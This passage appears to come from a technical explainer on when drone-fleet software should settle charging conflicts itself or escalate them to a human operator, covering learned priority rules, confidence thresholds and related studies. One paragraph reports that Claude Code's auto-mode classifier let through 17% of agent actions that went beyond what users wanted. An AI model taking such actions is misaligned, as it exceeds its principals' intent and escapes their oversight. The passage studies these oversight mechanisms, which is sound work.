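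No participant had advisories available all the time, so the experiment can't show whether help that appears only when needed is better than constant help. It also doesn't show how professional controllers would react. They may make fewer decisions that complicate their own work, but they probably also make longer plans, which the software could misinterpret.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does the routine checking instead of the user. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The standard rules block changes to shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create. This should stop some agents from settling conflicts without asking, though Anthropic gives no separate results for such cases.

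The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic doesn't regard auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes work.

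A user who hears from the agent only after three blocks may have been doing something else for an hour, much like Hart's participants. The agent's question should therefore explain what the software blocked and why, in addition to what any question about a conflict must contain. If conflicts are very rare, the operator could also practise on simulated ones, to be better prepared when a charging conflict occurs after months without one.

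## Learning a priority rule from the supervisor's choices

Engineers can estimate the weights of a priority rule from an operator's past decisions instead of guessing them before operation. A few hundred settled charging conflicts, for example, show how much urgency and battery shortage count in practice. For each conflict, the software stores the facts the operator could see and the choice the operator made, and the engineers fit a rule to these records. The software then applies the rule to new conflicts where it can predict the operator's choice with high confidence. It escalates the rest to the operator and adds the operator's answers to the record.

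### The logistic choice model

Let x_A and x_B be lists of numbers that describe two proposals, and w a list of weights. In the logistic choice model, the probability that the supervisor chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x_A − x_B))).

The term w·(x_A − x_B) is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. At the charging pad, A's urgency is 0.5 higher than B's and its battery shortage is 0.6 lower. With weights of 4 for urgency and 2 for battery shortage, the sum is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, which gives A a probability of 69%. With weights of 2 and 3, the sum is −0.8 and the probability is 31%.

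To fit the model, a computer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the record contains three conflicts:

| Urgency, A minus B | Battery shortage, A minus B | Operator chose | Probability of that choice, weights 4 and 2 | Probability of that choice, weights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.6 | B | 31% | 69% |
| +0.6 | −0.2 | A | 88% | 65% |
| +0.2 | −0.5 | B | 55% | 75% |
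| All three choices together | | | 15% | 33% |

The weights 2 and 3 fit this operator's choices better, but 20 and 30 would fit better still, because they make all three choices almost certain. The ratio between the weights determines which drone the model favours, and their size determines how strongly. With so few records, fitting would increase the weights without limit, and the software would treat its predictions as near certain after only three choices. Engineers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights. With more records, the fitted weights will stay small if the operator's choices vary from day to day.

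The model can learn only from what the record describes, so the lists should cover each drone's urgency and battery shortage as well as the two charging orders, including how many aircraft each order would force to land.

### How a threshold sets the number of questions

The software's confidence is the probability it gives to the likelier choice. If asking the supervisor costs a and a wrong decision costs L, acting without asking is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than a, which means that the confidence p must be above

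1 − a/L.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive this threshold by assuming that the person's answer is always right. If a mistake is as bad as asking 4 questions, the threshold is 75%, so the software would ask about the charging pad under either pair of weights. The two possible mistakes may also need different thresholds. If wrongly sending A first is as bad as asking 20 questions, because B may be lost, the software should be 95% sure before it sends A first.

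The earlier team of 10 drones has 22.5 conflicts an hour, and each decision takes 90 seconds. Suppose the software's confidence levels are accurate and that, out of every 100 conflicts, its confidence is 55% in 10 conflicts, 65% in 10, 75% in 15, 85% in 20 and 95% in 45.

| Threshold | Conflicts escalated, per 100 | Mistakes by the rule, per 100 | Operator's utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17 | 0% |
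| 70% | 20 | 9 | 11% |
| 80% | 35 | 5 | 20% |
| 90% | 55 | 2 | 31% |

A "mistake" here is a decision the operator would have made differently. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% adds 20 questions and prevents 3 mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if one mistake is worse than about 7 extra questions.

This trade-off is steeper for some tasks than for others. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a small program that imitates a "teacher" model in a video game. At a confidence threshold of 90%, the program would act alone in 90.8% of situations and agree with the teacher in 98.4% of those. It agreed with the teacher in 96.1% of all situations, which implies only about 73% agreement in the situations it would have passed on, so its confidence identified the hard situations well.

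People's choices are harder to predict. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether an AI assistant could share particular items of their data in imagined situations. Their model combined a person's earlier answers with those of similar people and predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model decided only the 25.9% of requests with the highest confidence, but the user would then have to decide the rest.

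The researchers scored the model only on answers of "always share" or "never share", which probably left out some of the hardest cases. People had allowed 69% of these requests, so a program that always said yes would have been 69% accurate. The model was 66.9% accurate without any of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% accurate with decisions from one to four earlier queries, which suggests that even a short record helps.

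Confidence figures can be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate it. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. If the threshold for acting is 75% confidence, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act when it is only 65% likely to be right.

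The models also differed in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when its prediction had about a 53% chance of being right, while for GPT-5-nano that point was 91%. After further training, one model chose correctly between acting and asking in practically every test when the prompt included each prediction's likely accuracy. Without that information, its score fell to about 84%. Engineers therefore have to measure the accuracy. For a charging rule, they can collect the conflicts in which the software was about 90% confident and count how often the operator agreed.

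A threshold also has to suit the person who receives the questions. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system passes to a person doesn't show whether the arrangement is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to those cases. If five conflicts are already waiting, another question delays all the later ones, so *a* should rise with the backlog and the threshold should fall. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) accounts for this delay from sharing one person in its rule for choosing which agent's question comes first.

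### Airport vehicles that copied people

*Strategy-based Learning Through Communication With Humans*, by Le and Pinkwart of Clausthal University of Technology, tested a simpler way of learning from people. It simulated an airport where autonomous vehicles carry passengers and compete for crossings, charging stations and check-in counters. When an autonomous vehicle met a human-controlled one at a crossing, the person could compare the urgency of the two vehicles' tasks, compare their batteries, or politely give way. The autonomous vehicle identified the strategy from the person's requests, such as "calculate task priority". The vehicles involved then rated the strategy, and a shared database added up the ratings. In later conflicts of the same kind, a vehicle that had learned from people used the strategy with the highest total.

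Le and Pinkwart ran 12 simulations, with 30 or 50 autonomous vehicles and up to 5 human-controlled ones. The table shows three of them.

| Vehicles | People's choices: polite / urgency / battery | Autonomous vehicles' choices: polite / urgency / battery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 autonomous, 2 human-controlled | 43% / 57% / 0% | 2% / 98% / 0% |
| 30 autonomous, 3 human-controlled | 40% / 31% / 29% | 98% / 0% / 2% |
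| 50 autonomous, 5 human-controlled | 41% / 41% / 19% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

The vehicles usually adopted the most common human strategy, but they applied it almost always, even though people had only a modest preference for it. People may have had good reasons to vary their strategy, for example by comparing batteries only when one was nearly empty, but the method does not store such conditions. Adding up ratings also favors strategies that more vehicles rate, since a strategy that ten vehicles rate 3 gets 30 points and beats one that four vehicles rate 5, which gets 20.

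With people present, 17 to 24 of 30 autonomous vehicles survived, compared with 7 without them. This is a weak test of learning from people, because a vehicle with no strategy didn't survive a conflict, so almost any rule would have helped. Le and Pinkwart also report that survival rose with the number of interactions between people and vehicles. For 50 vehicles, however, the correlation of 0.66 comes from six simulations and isn't statistically significant.

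### Learning one person's preferences from a few cases

The best way to resolve a conflict may depend on who owns the robot. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that has to put an apple in a sink where somebody is washing their hands. The robot could wait, speak to the person, find another sink, or ask its owner what to do.

COMMET sorts conflicts into four types, such as a missing object or a person in the way, and offers four solutions for each. Before the robot starts work, the owner picks a solution for 20 example conflicts, five of each type, and rates each one's urgency on a three-level scale. When the robot meets a conflict, the language model GPT-4o receives the five examples of that type, summarises the owner's preferences and picks a solution.

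In a test of conflict detection, COMMET classified 87.3% of situations correctly, but only 77.2% of those that contained a conflict. It first looks for a similar stored situation and calls a larger model if the similarity is below a threshold. This took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for the larger model alone, and was equally accurate. The researchers also designed a test of the preference predictions, in which users would rate the model's choices, but they report no results from it, so it is still unknown whether five examples are enough.

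In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such predictions using conflicts between calendar appointments. They created ten artificial users, each with hidden priorities that depended on their job. A language model picked one of five overlapping events in each of 104 conflicts spread over a year, and was shown the right answer after each decision. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing. Most models improved little or not at all over the year, even though they could see up to 20 earlier conflicts.

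The researchers then trained a small model to keep and update a written list of the user's apparent priorities. Its error rate was 12%, compared with 45% before training and 27% after ordinary training on correct answers. Its errors also fell by about 75% between the first and last quarters of the year. These users followed fixed rules, though, and the researchers warn that real people's decisions also depend on things a calendar doesn't record, such as tiredness. Software that settles most conflicts by itself also wouldn't be told the right answer every time.

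### From four robots to twelve

An operator with a large fleet may be unable to look at every robot, so the operator's choices there are a poor guide to what they would prefer. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, recorded people's choices with a few robots and used them to direct attention in a larger fleet. Their model gives each robot i a score φ_i and assumes that the operator takes control of it with probability

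exp(φ_i) / (exp(φ_1) + … + exp(φ_n)).

With two robots, this is the logistic choice model. A neural network calculates each robot's score from its situation, and training adjusts the network to make the operator's recorded choices as probable as possible.

The researchers first tested this with a simulated operator and robots that had to cross a hazardous video-game map. The model learned from choices among 4 robots and then picked from 12. It agreed with the simulated operator's scores 79% of the time. A simpler model, which learned to distinguish situations where the operator stepped in from those where the operator didn't, agreed 32% of the time. The simpler model may treat a robot as safe even if the operator left it alone only because another robot needed help more. For the same reason, a log of charging conflicts should include the drones that lost as well as the winner.

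Twelve people then did the task themselves. With 12 robots, they did significantly better when the software switched them to a robot every 15 time steps than when they chose for themselves. They also rated the work easier, at 4.5 out of 7 instead of 2.9. In a pilot version, the software only highlighted the suggested robot, which users tended to find confusing. The models differed between people. One predicted that its user would step in near the goal, and another near the health packs, in each case where that user's robots tended to fail. In a small demonstration with real robots, one of the researchers trained the model on two robots and then drove laps with three, and the assistance again improved the result.

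The robots all worked in separate environments, and the model assumes that one robot's score doesn't depend on the others. The model can therefore learn which alert an operator would open first, but not how the operator would settle a conflict between two robots. The researchers also note that people may change their priorities as the fleet grows, in which case a model trained on choices among four robots would give the wrong priorities for twelve.

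### Choices made in haste

If the operator made most of the recorded choices under time pressure, the fitted rule will reproduce hurried decisions. Suppose the operator picks the order that saves both flights 90% of the time in quiet periods but only 60% when several conflicts are waiting. If two thirds of the records come from busy periods, the overall rate is 70%, and the fitted rule will give only a weak preference to saving both flights.

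Leaving out the busy periods would correct this but might also remove a whole kind of conflict, such as those that occur when a headwind drains every battery. Engineers can instead include the number of waiting conflicts in the model, let that number change the other weights, and set it to zero when they use the rule to make decisions automatically. This works only if similar conflicts occurred in both quiet and busy periods. Otherwise, they have to show the operator some of the busy-period conflicts again later.

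Response times may also help, but they are easy to misread. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use the time a person takes to choose as a sign of how strongly they prefer the option, since people tend to choose faster when one option is much better, though *ResponseRank* also discusses complications in this relationship. Operators also choose quickly when they are hurried, so treating every quick choice as a strong preference would give the most hurried choices the most influence. The software should compare response times only between conflicts that the operator settled under similar time pressure.

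### Conflicts unlike those in the record

A fitted rule can give a very high probability for a conflict unlike any in the record. With weights of 4 on urgency and 2 on battery shortage, a drone that is ahead by 0.9 on urgency and behind by 0.1 on battery shortage has a predicted 97% chance of being chosen, even if the record contains no urgency gap above 0.6. The formula extends the pattern beyond the recorded cases. It would do the same if the drone were carrying an organ for transplant and every earlier delivery had been a blood sample.

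One participant in a study by Wu, Yang and colleagues mostly shared data about travel, health and the home but withheld data about finance, shopping and social contacts. The model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time, probably because it applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other.

One remedy is to escalate any conflict that differs too much from those in the record, regardless of the rule's confidence. COMMET uses a similarity threshold in a comparable way when detecting conflicts, but it consults a larger model instead of a person.

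Another way is to test a range of weights, as before, but take the range from the supervisor's recorded choices. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes an established method that asks for an answer only when the rules that fit all the earlier answers give different results. If u is the weight on urgency and 1 − u the weight on battery shortage, only values of u between 0.25 and about 0.55 fit all three choices in the first table. If A is now ahead by 0.3 on urgency and behind by 0.6 on battery shortage, B wins for every value in that range, so the software needn't ask the supervisor. If A is ahead by 0.5 and behind by 0.4, A wins only when u is above 0.44, so the software should ask, and the answer will narrow the range.

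This method reduces the number of questions without relying on a confidence figure, but a single careless answer can rule out the correct weights. It also can't detect a factor that none of the rules contains, so the operator still needs the fixed condition about forced landings.

### Conflicts that leave no choice to learn from

Once the rule settles a conflict, nobody learns what the operator would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court can observe whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. In a simple example, the paper shows that refitting a model on accepted cases alone can push the model to an extreme, because every observed case confirms its predictions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies software that gets a human answer only for the questions it passes to an expert, and only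 after each question has waited in the expert's queue.

The gap in the record does no harm if the model contains every factor that matters and the operator's preferences stay the same, because the escalated conflicts are then enough to estimate the weights. It becomes a problem when something changes, such as when medical deliveries switch from blood samples to routine medicines and the operator no longer wants them to go first. The software still gives them priority with high confidence, so it never escalates these conflicts and the record never shows that the operator disagrees. The record also lacks the operator's choice in conflicts that a default settles while the operator is busy.

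The operator can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of the easy cases. With the 90% threshold in the earlier table, the rule settles about 10 conflicts an hour, so reviewing one in twenty takes the operator less than a minute an hour. If the rule starts getting a fifth of these conflicts wrong, 14 reviews have a 96% chance of including at least one mistake, but collecting that many takes about 28 hours of operation. A team that needs to detect the change sooner has to sample more. When engineers refit the rule, they should count each sampled case twenty times so that easy conflicts make up the right share of the data.

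The operator should make these choices before seeing the rule's answer, because people also accept solutions they hadn't chosen, as the MUFASA controllers did. If the software recorded each accepted suggestion as the operator's own choice, the rule would be trained on its own suggestions. The operator can leave reviews until a quiet period.

A fitted rule should be tested on performance as well as agreement with the operator. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that software built to mimic an individual controller could make the whole system perform worse, and they recommend judging personalised advice against performance targets, however consistent the controller is. For the drones, performance could be measured by forced landings and late samples. If the fitted rule matches the operator's choices but as many aircraft are lost as under "medical first", the operator needs better information about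 each conflict before anyone copies their choices.
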